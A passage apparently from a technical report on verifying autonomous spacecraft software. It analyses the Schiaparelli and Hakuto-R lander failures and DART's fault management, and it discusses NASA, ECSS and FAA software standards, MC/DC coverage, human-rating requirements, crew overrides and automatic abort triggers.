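The cosine of a 165-degree tilt is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres becomes an altitude of −3.9 kilometres. The software had no check for impossible altitudes.

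| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The software triggers the parachute, and the rotation sensor reaches its limit soon afterwards |
| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on |
| 14:46:46 | After more than five seconds of conflict between the radar and the orientation estimate, the software starts to use the two together |
| 14:46:49 | The software releases the parachute because the calculated altitude is below the limit |
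| 14:46:51 | The landing thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop, about 3.7 kilometres above the ground |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |
| 14:48:05 | Planned time of landing |

The software switched off the thrusters once the lander's calculated energy fell below a set level. The energy per kilogram is *gh* + *v*²/2, where *g* is Martian gravity, *h* is altitude and *v* is the lander's speed. At a calculated altitude of −3.7 kilometres, *gh* is about −13,700 joules per kilogram, so the total would have been negative at any speed below about 165 metres per second. The lander was slower than that even at impact.

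The tests shared two assumptions with the software, one of which was that the parachute would open fairly gently. The simulators left out the rapid changes in a parachute's area that occur at supersonic speeds, and the inquiry concluded that these changes alone could explain the violent swinging. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the descent with a more detailed parachute model, the swinging exceeded the sensor's limit in a significant number of runs.

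The other assumption was that the flag would last only 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, a rate that the project's simulations had exceeded, a 15-millisecond flag would produce an error of about 2 degrees. The flag would have to last more than a second to produce an error of 165 degrees. After the sensor was delivered, nobody tested how it behaved at its limit, and the main hardware testbed could not feed simulated motion into it. Turning the sensor faster than its limit on the ground and timing the flag would have shown that the assumption was wrong. The inquiry thought the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds.

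A more realistic test would not necessarily have helped. The project had cancelled a high-altitude drop test of the parachute, but the inquiry found that the test would have missed the problem because it was planned for below the speed of sound.

Simple checks on board could also have caught the error. An altitude cannot be negative, or change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within a second, and the radar could not have received echoes from the ground if the lander had been upside down. After detecting the error, the software would also have needed another way to land. The inquiry thought this was possible because the software could have worked out the lander's tilt from the radar.

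### Hakuto-R: a cliff on the new route

The Hakuto-R lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres on April 26, 2023. According to ispace's own analysis (2023), the lander crossed the rim of a crater on its way to the landing site, and the ground below it dropped by about 3 kilometres. The altimeter correctly measured a sharp rise in altitude, but the measurement differed from the software's estimate by much more than the software allowed for. The software therefore classified the altimeter as faulty and stopped using its readings.

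The lander then completed its planned deceleration using the estimate alone. When its estimated altitude reached zero, it was upright and descending at less than 1 metre per second, but it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. It continued down slowly until it ran out of propellant, then fell. In lunar gravity, a fall from 5 kilometres lasts about 80 seconds and ends at roughly 127 metres per second. The cliff accounts for about 3 of the 5 kilometres, and ispace does not explain the rest.

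ispace had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. Its many landing simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. jatan.space's *Moon Monday #129* reports that ispace's chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, said the company chose the final site only a month before the December 2022 launch and had tested extensively for an earlier site on a plain.

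The ispace lander's failure was probably the easiest of the three to prevent. Schiaparelli's engineers needed a better understanding of supersonic parachutes, but ispace needed only to simulate the descent over a map of the new route. The software could also have checked the altimeter's readings again when its altitude estimate reached zero without a touchdown, but by then the lander may not have had enough propellant to land from 5 kilometres.

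### How fault management made things worse

The software on DART, Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R detected a real conflict in its data, then followed a fixed rule that made it use the wrong value. DART's software discarded its own estimate and adopted the faulty GPS velocity. Schiaparelli's designers had considered only radar faults, so the software never checked whether the orientation was wrong. Hakuto-R's software used its own altitude estimate instead of readings from a working altimeter.

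Livingstone, by contrast, could keep both a stuck valve and a broken sensor as candidate explanations. Its values would have been too coarse to guide a landing, but a lander could similarly compare several explanations before rejecting a sensor.

DART's investigators also found that the mission's failure analysis had covered the complete loss of navigation components but not their degraded performance. A sensor that has failed completely is easier to detect than one that produces plausible but wrong readings. Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, found a similar pattern in 55 software incidents between 1962 and 2023, most of them in aerospace. In 85%, the software produced wrong output, and in the other 15% it stopped or lagged badly. Prokop judged that a restart would have solved the problem in only four cases. Resets did not solve DART's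 problem, because each one brought back the same wrong velocity.

Fault management also contributed to the more recent loss of a NASA lunar orbiter. *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (Melito, 2025) attributes the failure to many erroneous onboard fault-management actions combined with a solar array problem.

### Code, requirements and late changes

Ordinary coding mistakes played a small part in the three failures:

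| Mission | Error in the code or its design | Wrong or missing requirement | Change during the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | Known velocity error left uncorrected, and navigation too sensitive to it | Vague requirements for collision avoidance | Gain lowered shortly before launch |
| Schiaparelli | Wrong sign in the handling of the rotation limit, which did not affect the outcome | No specified limit on how long the flag could last, and no check for impossible altitudes | Backup electronics removed to save money |
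| Hakuto-R | None reported | Filter that could reject a working altimeter | Landing site moved after the design review |

Verifying Schiaparelli's software against its specification could have done little to catch the sign error. The specification did not define how to handle the sign, and the programmers accurately copied the error from the algorithm they were given. The inquiry therefore concluded that the software had performed as expected.

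Prokop classified ten of the 55 incidents as traditional programming errors. In 40% of the incidents, engineers could have prevented the problem by adding code for a situation they had not anticipated. Tests based only on the existing code and requirements are unlikely to find such gaps. The classifications were subjective, and the set includes only incidents with credible records, so the percentages may not hold for spacecraft software in general. The set does not include Schiaparelli. Prokop placed Hakuto-R in the missing-code group and DART among errors in existing logic, and judged that both teams could reasonably have found their problems beforehand.

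The evidence about how these errors arose is stronger for some missions than for others. An independent inquiry with members from several agencies and universities investigated the Schiaparelli crash, while ispace investigated its own and published only a short statement. Leveson noted the same weakness in earlier spacecraft investigations, several of which blamed the software but never examined how it had been developed.

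Engineers already knew about this kind of failure before DART flew. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021) describes three earlier examples. The first Ariane 5 rocket reused Ariane 4 software that nobody had tested on the new rocket's trajectory, and it broke up in 1996. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 because a ground program used English units instead of metric ones. The program's acceptance test missed the error because the reference file contained the same mistake. Mars Polar Lander probably crashed later that year because its software registered a jolt from the opening legs as touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew the leg sensors could give this false signal, but the software requirements did not mention it.

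Remote Agent's deadlock was a different kind of error because it depended on timing. More test runs, or better control over the order of the tasks, might have revealed it without better knowledge of conditions in space. More runs of Hakuto-R's software over the wrong terrain, however, would only have produced more successful simulated landings. DART's investigators recommended verifying and validating simulators as rigorously as flight software.

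### Would formal methods have helped?

A model checker could find Remote Agent's deadlock using only a description of how the two tasks worked. For these three spacecraft, it would also have needed a model of sensors, parachutes or terrain, and engineers could have put the same wrong assumptions into that model.

DART is the best case for formal analysis, because its requirements already stated how large the velocity error could be. An analyst could have let the error take any value in that range and checked this property:

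□(*reset* → ◇□¬*reset*)

After any reset, the software must eventually stop resetting. The endless cycle of resets in flight violated this rule. An exhaustive search is harder here than for Remote Agent's tasks because position and speed vary continuously. A modest set of simulations might have found the same problem with less effort. A simpler tool that traced where the program used each value could have shown the team that the GPS velocity was in use after all.

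For Schiaparelli, a proof that assumed the sensor's saturation flag lasted 15 milliseconds could have been correct and still missed the failure. If the model had allowed the flag to last for any length of time, the model checker could have found a run in which the thrusters stopped far above the ground. But the team did not expect the lander to rotate fast enough to saturate the sensor, so it had little reason to include that case.

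Hakuto-R's filter worked as designed, rejecting altitude readings far from the estimate. To prove that it would never reject a working altimeter, engineers would have had to specify how abruptly the ground could rise or fall along the route. The proof might have prevented the crash, but only if someone had checked that limit against a map again after the landing site changed.

The GNC V&V Working Group's *Looking to the Future* (2024), by guidance and navigation specialists from NASA, ESA and several European institutes, concludes that current verification methods are not ready for the next generation of autonomous systems. The group recommends that engineers plan how to validate an algorithm, ideally with a mathematical proof, while still designing it. It also warns that the standard measures of a control system's stability do not hold for software that adapts in flight.

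## What rules must autonomous flight software satisfy?

Planners and diagnosis programs must satisfy the same rules as other flight software. NASA, Europe's space standards body and the US Federal Aviation Administration all require more evidence when a failure could do more harm. Few of their requirements depend on whether the software makes its own decisions. The rules suit flight termination software, which makes one narrow decision, but fit planners less well because they don't specify how thoroughly a team must test a domain model or the plans that a search can produce.

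### NASA's software classes

NASA (2022) sets its software requirements in directive NPR 7150.2D, which took effect in March 2022 and expires on March 8, 2027. The directive divides software into six classes by purpose and by how much depends on it.

| Class | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Human spaceflight | Life support, docking, launch aborts |
| B | Operating an uncrewed spacecraft or achieving its main objectives | Navigation, fault protection |
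| C | Supporting a mission or achieving secondary objectives | CubeSat software, simulators for testing flight software |
| D | Basic science, engineering and research | Ground tools for mission planning |
| E | Exploring a design concept | Early prototypes |
| F | Business and general computing | Payroll |

By these definitions, a planner that runs a Mars rover belongs in class B, and one on a CubeSat such as IPEX belongs in class C. The same reasoning engine can face different requirements on different missions. A prototype planner may start in class E, but it should move to a higher class once a project decides to fly it, even as a test. Tashakkor's *Verification and Validation of the OS for NASA* counts about 100 requirements for projects in classes A and B, 93 for class C, 65 for class D and 12 for class E.

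The project manager chooses the class and defines the criteria for accepting the software. Two officials called technical authorities, one for engineering and one for software assurance, must agree on the class. A project can ask for relief from a requirement, but it must record the reason and the risk, and the responsible authority must approve the request. If the change puts people at risk, they or their official representative must also agree to it. JPL must follow the directive only as far as its contract with NASA specifies.

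### The test for safety-critical software

Projects decide separately whether software is safety-critical. The current rules for this are in revision B of NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022). They depend on hazard analysis, in which engineers list the conditions that could cause harm and work out how to control them. Tashakkor quotes the standard's five criteria. Software is safety-critical if the analysis shows that it does at least one of the following:

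- causes a hazard or contributes to one
- controls or mitigates a hazard
- controls safety-critical functions
- limits the damage if a hazardous event occurs
- detects a potentially hazardous state, reports it and corrects it

A planner could meet the first criterion through a single type of command. Earth Observing-1's planner, for example, could have turned the satellite towards the Sun with its camera covers open. Engineers are supposed to consider independent protection when they define a hazard, so the safeguards beneath a planner may affect whether it meets the criterion.

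Safety-critical and mission-critical software must start in a known safe state, check the integrity of its inputs, and check that conditions are right before issuing a safety-critical command. No single software action may trigger an identified hazard. Earth Observing-1's executive followed the rule about commands by checking the camera covers before each turn.

One of the design rules fits autonomous software less well. It requires an operator to take at least two independent actions to override a software function, which protects against accidental overrides. But Remote Agent's team relied on being able to shut the software down with a single command. That command would need an exemption today if a shutdown counts as an override.

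### Traceability and independent assessment

Projects in classes A to C must keep records that link each software requirement to the higher-level requirement behind it, any related hazard, the design, the code, the tests and any defects. Suppose engineers identify sunlight on an open camera as a hazard and write a requirement that the satellite must not start a turn with the covers open. A reviewer can follow the links from that requirement to the code that checks the covers and the test of that code. A reviewer can also follow the links in reverse to find code that no requirement calls for. Projects must verify every hazard-related requirement by test. The records can reveal untested requirements but not hazards that nobody identified.

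NASA also requires independent verification and validation, an assessment by an organisation separate from the developers, for its most important projects. *Software Independent Verification and Validation* lists these as human spaceflight, projects costing more than $1 billion and those with significant radioactive material, but it takes these criteria from an earlier edition of NASA's project rules. Some medium-sized projects also need the assessment if NASA will accept little risk to their payloads.

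To be independent, the assessors must take no part in developing the software, report to different managers from the developers, and have a budget the developers do not control. NASA's Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Facility does the work unless the agency approves another provider. The assessors examine requirements, designs and code to check whether the software will do what it should, avoid what it shouldn't and cope with adverse conditions.

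An independent assessment group could question a domain model's assumptions as well as its test results. A published assessment would strengthen the evidence for Perseverance's planner, which JPL both built and tested. However, the assessors concentrate on the parts of a project they consider riskiest, so they may not examine its planner in detail.

### Testing every condition in a decision

NASA requires tests of safety-critical code to achieve 100% modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A decision is a point where the program chooses what to do, and a condition is one of the true-or-false statements the choice depends on. The tests must make every decision and every condition come out both true and false, and show that each condition can change the decision by itself. They must also exercise every entry and exit point in the code.

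Suppose a satellite may turn towards the Sun only if its pointing system is ready (A) and either its camera covers are closed (B) or it is in the Earth's shadow (C). The decision is A and (B or C). Its three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A: pointing system ready | B: covers closed | C: in shadow | Turn allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
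| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes, so A affects the decision independently. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests. For ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to test every combination. NASA expects a project that cannot achieve full coverage to list the untested conditions and request a waiver.

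A weaker criterion, decision coverage, requires only that the decision come out "yes" once and "no" once, which tests 1 and 2 would provide. If the programmer confused shadow with sunlight and wrote A and (B or not C), the program would still pass both tests. Test 3 would expose the mistake, because the program would allow the satellite to turn towards the Sun in daylight with its covers open.

Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many aviation software developers called the MC/DC requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. The paper attributes some of the difficulty to a lack of information about the method. NASA's *Code Coverage for Safety Critical Software* acknowledges that projects often cannot achieve full coverage of commercial operating systems such as VxWorks. They may rely partly on the supplier's certification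 and earlier tests, as long as they test the critical functions thoroughly. For concurrent software, this leaves less direct evidence about the scheduler.

### The European standards

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a group of space agencies and industry, publishes the European counterparts. ECSS-E-ST-40C covers software engineering, and ECSS-Q-ST-80C covers software product assurance, including quality and safety. ECSS revised both in April 2025. A customer such as ESA makes the standards binding by including them in a contract. The customer accepts the software after formal reviews of the supplier's evidence.

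ECSS assigns software to categories A to D by how severe the consequences of a failure would be. Category A covers catastrophic consequences, such as loss of life. Software that could end an uncrewed mission without endangering anyone usually belongs in category B. The engineering standard sets the coverage targets below for these categories, and NASA suggests the same figures for its own classes A to D.

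| Type of coverage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every statement runs | 100% | 100% | Agreed | Agreed |
| Every decision comes out both true and false | 100% | 100% | Agreed | Agreed |
| MC/DC | 100% | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |

"Agreed" means that the supplier and customer, or at NASA the project and its technical authority, settle on a coverage figure and measure the result. A planner on an uncrewed European probe may therefore fly without full MC/DC. NASA requires 100% MC/DC for safety-critical software in any of these four classes, regardless of the suggested figures.

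A separate standard, ECSS-E-ST-70-11C (2008), defines four levels of autonomy for carrying out a mission:

| Level | What the spacecraft can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Follow commands from the ground in real time, with limited functions on board for its own safety | A satellite under direct control during a ground contact |
| E2 | Carry out operations that people planned in advance | A satellite running a list of timed commands |
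| E3 | Adapt its operations to events on board | A satellite that starts a stored procedure when a sensor detects a fire |
| E4 | Pursue goals and change its own plan | Deep Space 1 under Remote Agent |

Perseverance falls between E3 and E4, because its planner makes new schedules but people choose the activities.

The standard grades fault management separately. At level F1, the spacecraft puts itself into a safe configuration after a failure. At F2, it also returns to normal operations by itself. Remote Agent was designed for F2, while a conventional satellite that relies on safe mode is at F1.

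These levels help a customer specify what a spacecraft should do, but they do not determine how much evidence its software needs. An E4 planner that only chooses which images to take could do less harm if it failed than E2 software that fires an engine at a fixed time. It makes sense to base the amount of evidence on the consequences of failure, but testers must also examine a wider range of behaviour at E4 than at E2.

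### Autonomous flight termination

In the United States, companies need an FAA licence for most commercial launches and re-entries. The applicant supplies evidence, and the FAA decides whether it satisfies section 450.141, the regulation on computing systems. AC 450.141-1A, the FAA's August 2021 guidance on this regulation, describes acceptable ways to comply. It concerns public safety, so it doesn't cover software whose failure could only ruin the customer's mission.

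An applicant must identify any software or data that could endanger the public and rate its criticality. The rating combines how severe the harm could be with how much control the software has over it. In one scheme the FAA accepts, software is "autonomous" if it controls potentially dangerous hardware and nothing else could detect and stop a mistake in time. It is "semi-autonomous" if an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene.

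A simple timer could be "autonomous" in this sense if nothing could override it, while a sophisticated planner with a reliable cut-off could be semi-autonomous, because the term has little to do with making choices. For safety-critical items, the applicant must include tests by a team independent of the developers' part of the organisation. Nobody may approve their own work. The guidance's suggested tests include statement and decision coverage, but not modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

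Flight termination software shows that regulators can accept an onboard decision that public safety depends on. A flight termination system ends a rocket's flight if the rocket threatens people on the ground. Traditionally, a safety officer watched the rocket's path and sent the command. An autonomous system makes the decision on board, and SpaceX's Falcon 9 has used one since February 2017.

The software repeatedly calculates where the rocket would land if its engines stopped immediately and there were no air resistance. On flat ground, a rocket at height *h*, with upward speed *v*<sub>z</sub>, would take this long to land:

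*t* = (*v*<sub>z</sub> + √(*v*<sub>z</sub>² + 2*gh*)) / *g*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A rocket 20 kilometres high and climbing at 500 metres per second would land after about 133 seconds. If it were also moving horizontally at 600 metres per second, it would land about 80 kilometres further on. Real systems also account for the Earth's curvature and rotation. The software can end the flight if the predicted impact point crosses a boundary on a map.

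The boundary is data, and an error in it could be as dangerous as an error in the code, so the FAA's sample requirements include a numerical limit for it. If a reasonably foreseeable failure occurs in any significant period of flight, the boundary must keep the expected number of casualties from that failure to no more than 0.001. Another sample requirement prohibits other software from using the flight safety system's memory or processor.

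The FAA accepts a development process that complies with RCC 319-19, a 2019 standard for flight termination systems from the Range Commanders Council, which represents US test ranges. The FAA warns applicants to consider the standard's requirements carefully before adapting them to other kinds of system.

The decision to destroy a rocket in flight is much easier to test than a planner's decisions. Engineers can calculate the correct impact point for any position and speed and compare it with the software's result. But flight termination software depends on accurate navigation. If its estimate of position or speed is wrong, it could destroy a healthy rocket or let a dangerous one continue.

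### What full coverage leaves out

Suppose a team moves the camera-cover rule from ordinary code into a planner's domain model. The planning engine's code then needs only a general decision, such as "reject the activity if it breaks any rule", and a test model with one or two rules can exercise that decision completely. The engine could therefore reach 100% MC/DC before anyone has written the camera-cover rule, and it would stay at 100% if that rule were wrong or missing.

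NASA's limit on complexity has a similar weakness. The cyclomatic complexity of a safety-critical component, which is roughly its number of yes-or-no decisions plus one, may not exceed 15. Remote Agent's planner had more than 200 constraints. Writing each as a decision in ordinary code would have added at least 200 to the total. In a domain model, the constraints add nothing to the engine's score. Moving rules into data therefore lowers the measured complexity without simplifying the spacecraft's behaviour.

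Coverage is also a poor measure of how well tests exercise long sequences of choices. For example, a planner might place each activity if its time slot is free and the battery has enough charge. Three tests give full MC/DC for that decision, but with 20 activities it can produce about a million patterns of activities placed and left out. Even if some of these patterns are impossible, three tests cannot show that all the rest produce safe plans.

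Full coverage would probably not have caught Remote Agent's deadlock, because the criterion requires tests to make each comparison both true and false, but doesn't require them to cover every possible ordering of concurrent tasks.

Other requirements come closer to addressing domain models. NASA requires acceptance tests for loaded or uplinked data and rules that affect how a spacecraft's software behaves. These tests should cover normal and off-nominal conditions. The FAA includes data and databases in its definition of software. NASA also requires projects to use validated simulators when they qualify flight software, which addresses the kind of error that misled DART's testers.

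However, these requirements do not define full coverage of a domain model. Remote Agent's plan checker offered a starting point by recording which constraints each plan exercised. By analogy with MC/DC, a team could remove each constraint in turn and check that at least one test plan changes. This would reveal constraints that the tests never used, but not rules missing from the model.

### The gap in guidance and control

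The GNC V&V Working Group has identified a related problem in guidance, navigation and control software. Besides NASA and ESA, its members now include the French, German and Italian space agencies and two French research institutions. In February 2024 it called for new analysis tools, better training and a plan for developing verification methods. Girouart, Casasco and colleagues presented the group's findings to European spacecraft engineers that October in *V&V Challenges for Modern GNC Systems* (2024).

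Control engineers traditionally measure how much stronger or more delayed a system's response could become before the system went unstable. Girouart and colleagues consider these measures, called gain and phase margins, inadequate for modern systems. They also report that conventional Monte Carlo testing cannot identify the conditions that lead to failure. One reason is that random test cases can easily miss a small range of dangerous conditions.

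They suggest using optimisation to steer simulations towards the worst cases, and mathematical methods that examine a range of uncertain values at once. Either approach could have exposed DART's sensitivity to GPS velocity errors. The group also wants engineers to build requirements and uncertainties into their models from the start, so that they can check them formally.

Girouart and colleagues say that some of these methods already exist but that industry still relies mainly on conventional tools. They ask space agencies to publish examples in which the traditional measures fail and to propose replacements. They also want companies to see evidence of how much time and money the new methods would save. For this purpose, NASA and the Aerospace Corporation have developed a test problem in which researchers must point a space telescope precisely and show how they would verify their solution.

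The group based its conclusions on seminars, a workshop and its members' experience, so they are expert judgements, not measured failure rates. It also focuses on algorithms that control motion. Methods for continuous quantities such as position and speed could help test a lander's navigation, but they would not alone show that a planner's domain model contains the right rules. The group has asked agencies to develop standards for certifying that guidance and control systems can tolerate uncertainty. Planners need a comparable standard for their domain models, and NASA could include one when it replaces its software directive in 2027.

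## Why does a crew change what must be shown?

An uncrewed probe can often respond to a fault by entering safe mode and waiting for engineers on Earth. A crewed vehicle cannot do this while it is climbing to orbit, re-entering the atmosphere or losing cabin air. NASA therefore requires vital functions to keep working without help from Earth. It also requires that the crew be able to override the software and fly by hand. Engineers have to test the software, the crew's controls and the handover between them.

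Remote Agent's team could accept a planner that failed for about 0.5% of start times because Deep Space 1 could wait in standby, which a capsule cannot do during re-entry.

### What human-rating requires

Human-rating is the process of accepting a space system as safe enough to carry people. NASA (2023) lists the technical requirements in *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating*. NASA took the text unchanged from an older directive and has postponed many of its experts' comments to a later revision. That revision should better suit its Moon programme and commercial partners. NASA's administrator must certify a vehicle before its first crewed flight.

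Most of the requirements aim to prevent catastrophic events. An event is catastrophic if it kills or permanently disables someone on board, or destroys a major part of the crewed vehicle in a way that could do so. The table lists the main requirements that affect software and the kind of evidence needed for each.

| Requirement | What the vehicle must do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3.1 | Survive any single failure without a catastrophic event | Hazard analysis, and tests that inject each failure |
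| 4.3.3 and 4.3.4 | Survive a mistaken command, even after another failure | Human error analysis, and tests that combine mistakes with failures |
| 4.3.5 | Limit the harm if critical software behaves dangerously | Tests in which that software gives wrong outputs |
| 4.3.9 | Keep vital functions running without Earth | Simulations with no radio link, and tests of recovery from faults |
| 4.4.2 | Let the crew override the software, unless the switch would itself be catastrophic | Tests of the handover in each phase of flight |
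| 4.5.1 | Let the crew fly by hand, except in part of the ascent | Pilots' ratings in a realistic cockpit |
| 4.7.1.3 | Abort automatically if the rocket is about to fail | Simulated failures, and estimates of false alarms |

Human-rating requirements apply in addition to the rules for class A software, NASA's strictest class. NASA's *7.24*, a page of its software handbook, counts 14 human-rating requirements that concern software. It excludes the requirement for an automatic abort, although software usually triggers one.

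NASA's reason for requirement 4.3.5 is that it is very difficult to prove that complex software has no hazardous behaviour, so the vehicle needs a way to limit the damage from any that remains. Even a team with excellent test results has to show what happens when the software goes wrong. A vehicle must also meet a limit on the probability of losing the crew, but NASA treats the calculated probability as only one part of the case for safety because it depends on uncertain assumptions.

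### Working without Earth

In requirement 4.3.9, "autonomous" means independent of Earth. NASA uses "automated" for control by a machine instead of a person. An astronaut who works a valve by hand could therefore satisfy the requirement even if the spacecraft had no autonomy software, such as a planner or a diagnosis program.

NASA's *HR-39*, the handbook page on this requirement, also asks engineers to consider a crew that is absent or incapacitated, in which case the software has to make the vehicle safe by itself. Tests for that case must run from the first fault to a safe state with no human input. If the solution relies on the crew, the team must instead show that astronauts can do the job in time with the instruments on board.

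HR-39 also requires tests showing that the software can handle all normal and off-nominal scenarios without human intervention. No test campaign can cover them all, so in practice what must be tested depends on which scenarios the hazard analysis includes. NASA also wants the flight operations team to take part in the simulations, which is more useful because operators are likely to know of situations that the programmers never considered.

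Orion, the capsule that NASA uses for its Moon missions, has a program that must work when the radio link does not. Its optical navigation software photographs the Earth or the Moon and measures the apparent size and position of the disc. From these it calculates the capsule's distance and direction, much as Apollo crews did with a sextant. Prokop, Dorney and colleagues, in *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy*, give figures for its testing:

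| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Lines of flight software | 8,800 |
| Lines of test software | 35,400 |
| Tests of single units of code | 2,769 |
| Verification tests in normal conditions | 16,618 |
| Verification tests in off-nominal conditions | 1,935 |
| Synthetic images, normal | 3,382 |
| Synthetic images, off-nominal | 2,299 |

The test software was four times as long as the program it tested. Even so, code reviews found 49 major problems, out of 61 found in all reviews. The synthetic images could have shared an error with the software, as the simulators did for DART and Schiaparelli. NASA therefore used real photographs from Artemis I, the uncrewed 2022 flight around the Moon, for the final validation. An uncrewed flight of the same vehicle is the best way to check for such errors before a crew depends on the software.

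The image software has a narrow task, and engineers can calculate the correct answer. A planner that managed a crew's air, power and heating would need far more test cases and would be much harder to judge.

NASA has a separate set of rules for systems beyond Earth orbit other than Orion and its rocket. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) replaces "autonomous" with the clearer "autonomous-from-Earth". It also allows an exception for slow hazards. If a fault would take days to become dangerous and another spacecraft is there to bring the crew home, the system may not have to control that fault without help from Earth. On the way to Mars, no spacecraft could bring the crew home within days, so the exception would help much less.

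### Taking over from the software

Requirement 4.4.2 covers high-level decisions, such as a change of mode or an automatic abort, and requirement 4.5.1 covers flying. NASA considers it best to give the crew a separate flight control system that bypasses a faulty one. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the automatic guidance and command any flight path that the flight control system can produce. A menu of options calculated by the guidance software does not meet this minimum, because an error in the guidance could affect every option.

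The exception covers roughly the first 30 kilometres of the climb from Earth. To avoid breaking up or overheating there, the rocket has to stay so close to its planned path that a pilot could only follow the guidance.

A crew override is a safeguard only if the crew has time to use it. Suppose an astronaut needs eight seconds to notice a fault, decide what to do and take the controls. If a capsule is 20 metres from a space station and drifting towards it at 0.1 metres per second, the crew has 200 seconds before contact. If an engine swings to one side low in the atmosphere, the rocket may break up within two seconds. A team has to work out how much time is available in each phase of flight and then measure how long real crews take to respond, preferably when they are tired and do not expect a fault.

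The crew also needs information that does not come from the faulty program. DART's software calculated that the spacecraft was retreating from the satellite it was about to hit. A pilot who saw only those figures would have had no reason to intervene, but the view through a window would have provided one. NASA lists windows, video, displays and telemetry among the tools for manual control, and requires testing them in a cockpit.

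The controls must also be easy to use. Test pilots rate a vehicle on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent to 10 for uncontrollable. NASA requires a rating of 1 to 3 when nothing has degraded the flight controls. It may accept a worse rating after a failure, which is when a crew is most likely to take over. Tests of manual control in a healthy vehicle therefore cover the easier case.

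Control may also return to the software afterwards, and the software then has to continue from a state it did not plan for. Earth Observing-1's planner dropped a planned radio contact because operators had switched on the transmitter by hand, which its model did not allow for. Astronauts on a crewed vehicle can intervene at almost any moment, so a planner's tests would have to include interruptions at many points and plans that start from whatever state the crew leaves the vehicle in.

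NASA applies a similar rule to uncrewed spacecraft that approach a crewed one. The crew must be able to monitor the approaching spacecraft's path and at least command it to hold, continue or back away. DART had no way to receive commands, so it could not have met this rule.

### One failure and one mistake

A crewed vehicle must survive any single failure without a catastrophic event, although NASA exempts items such as the main structure, which engineers protect with safety margins instead. Emergency equipment does not count towards meeting this requirement. If a rocket explodes, the vehicle has failed the requirement even if the capsule escapes and the crew lives. Returning home early with the normal systems does count.

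The vehicle must also survive at least one mistaken command from an operator, including one in mission control, even after any single failure. NASA's *HR-34* explains that people make more mistakes under stress, and a failure causes stress. If one of two engine controllers breaks down, for example, an astronaut who means to switch it off could switch off the working one instead. The handbook suggests that the software accept a single command to disable a controller while another is available, but require two separate commands to disable the last one.

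This requirement greatly increases the number of test cases. With 200 possible failures and 300 possible commands, testing each by itself takes 500 cases. Testing every failure with every command takes 60,000, and repeating these in ten phases of flight takes 600,000. Hazard analysis can remove most of them because, for example, a wrong command to a cabin light does not matter after an engine fault. But the result then depends on whether the analysts recognised every combination that matters.

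Safeguards against crew mistakes can conflict with the crew's right to override the software. A confirmation prompt protects against an accidental command but delays an astronaut who has two seconds to act. A block on "unsafe" commands relies on the software to judge what is safe, but an override exists for when that judgement is wrong. Testing only for mistakes would favour more safeguards, so a team also needs to measure how long the crew takes to give correct emergency commands.

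### False alarms can kill too

Some failures during launch spread faster than a person can react. NASA therefore requires the vehicle to start an abort automatically when it detects that the rocket is about to fail. The crew and ground controllers must also be able to start one, because they may have information the software doesn't have. If the software misses a failure, the crew could die, but a needless abort ends a good mission and exposes them to a violent escape.

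Prokop and colleagues describe how NASA handles this on the Space Launch System, the rocket that carries Orion. Its fault management has more than 200 algorithms, and engineers identified more than 1,600 failure scenarios. They run each algorithm in a model of the system's states and in a simulation of the rocket's physics, then test it formally in two software laboratories. These tests show that the algorithm works as written. To decide whether the rocket should have the algorithm, analysts estimate how many crew losses it would prevent and compare this with how many missions it would end by mistake. Engineers, mission controllers and astronauts also give their judgement.

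A simple calculation shows why a trigger that works perfectly in tests may still be a bad idea. The net reduction in the probability of losing the crew is:

*pds* − *fa*

Here *p* is the probability of the failure on one flight, *d* is the probability that the trigger detects it in time, and *s* is how much an abort lowers the crew's risk of death in that failure. The trigger also adds risk, which depends on *f*, the probability of a false alarm, and *a*, the probability that a needless abort kills the crew.

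As an invented example, suppose *d* is 90%, *s* is 80%, false alarms occur on one flight in 5,000, and a needless abort is fatal one time in 20. False alarms would then kill a crew once in 100,000 flights. If the failure occurs once in 2,000 flights, the trigger saves a crew about once in 2,800 flights and is worth having. If the failure occurs once in a million flights, the trigger saves a crew only once in 1.4 million flights, so it kills crews about 14 times as often as it saves them. Engineers therefore can't judge a trigger only by its response to failures. They also need long simulations of healthy flights, with noisy sensors and strong winds, to estimate *f*.

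The abort must also work with the rocket's flight termination system. When that system is triggered, the capsule must escape automatically, and the rocket's destruction must be delayed long enough for the capsule to get clear. SpaceX tested its automatic termination system on 13 Falcon 9 flights in "shadow mode", in which the software made decisions but could not carry them out. The target was 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence. At that confidence, 13 flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 21%, so most of the evidence had to come from ground tests. Shadow flights are still useful because they expose the software to real sensor data, and a false alarm does no harm.

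### A second program

Spare computers protect against a broken computer but not against a bug in the software they all run. If a calculation divides by zero, every computer may stop at the same moment, and a vote between them cannot help because they all fail in the same way. Bayt calls this a common-mode failure.

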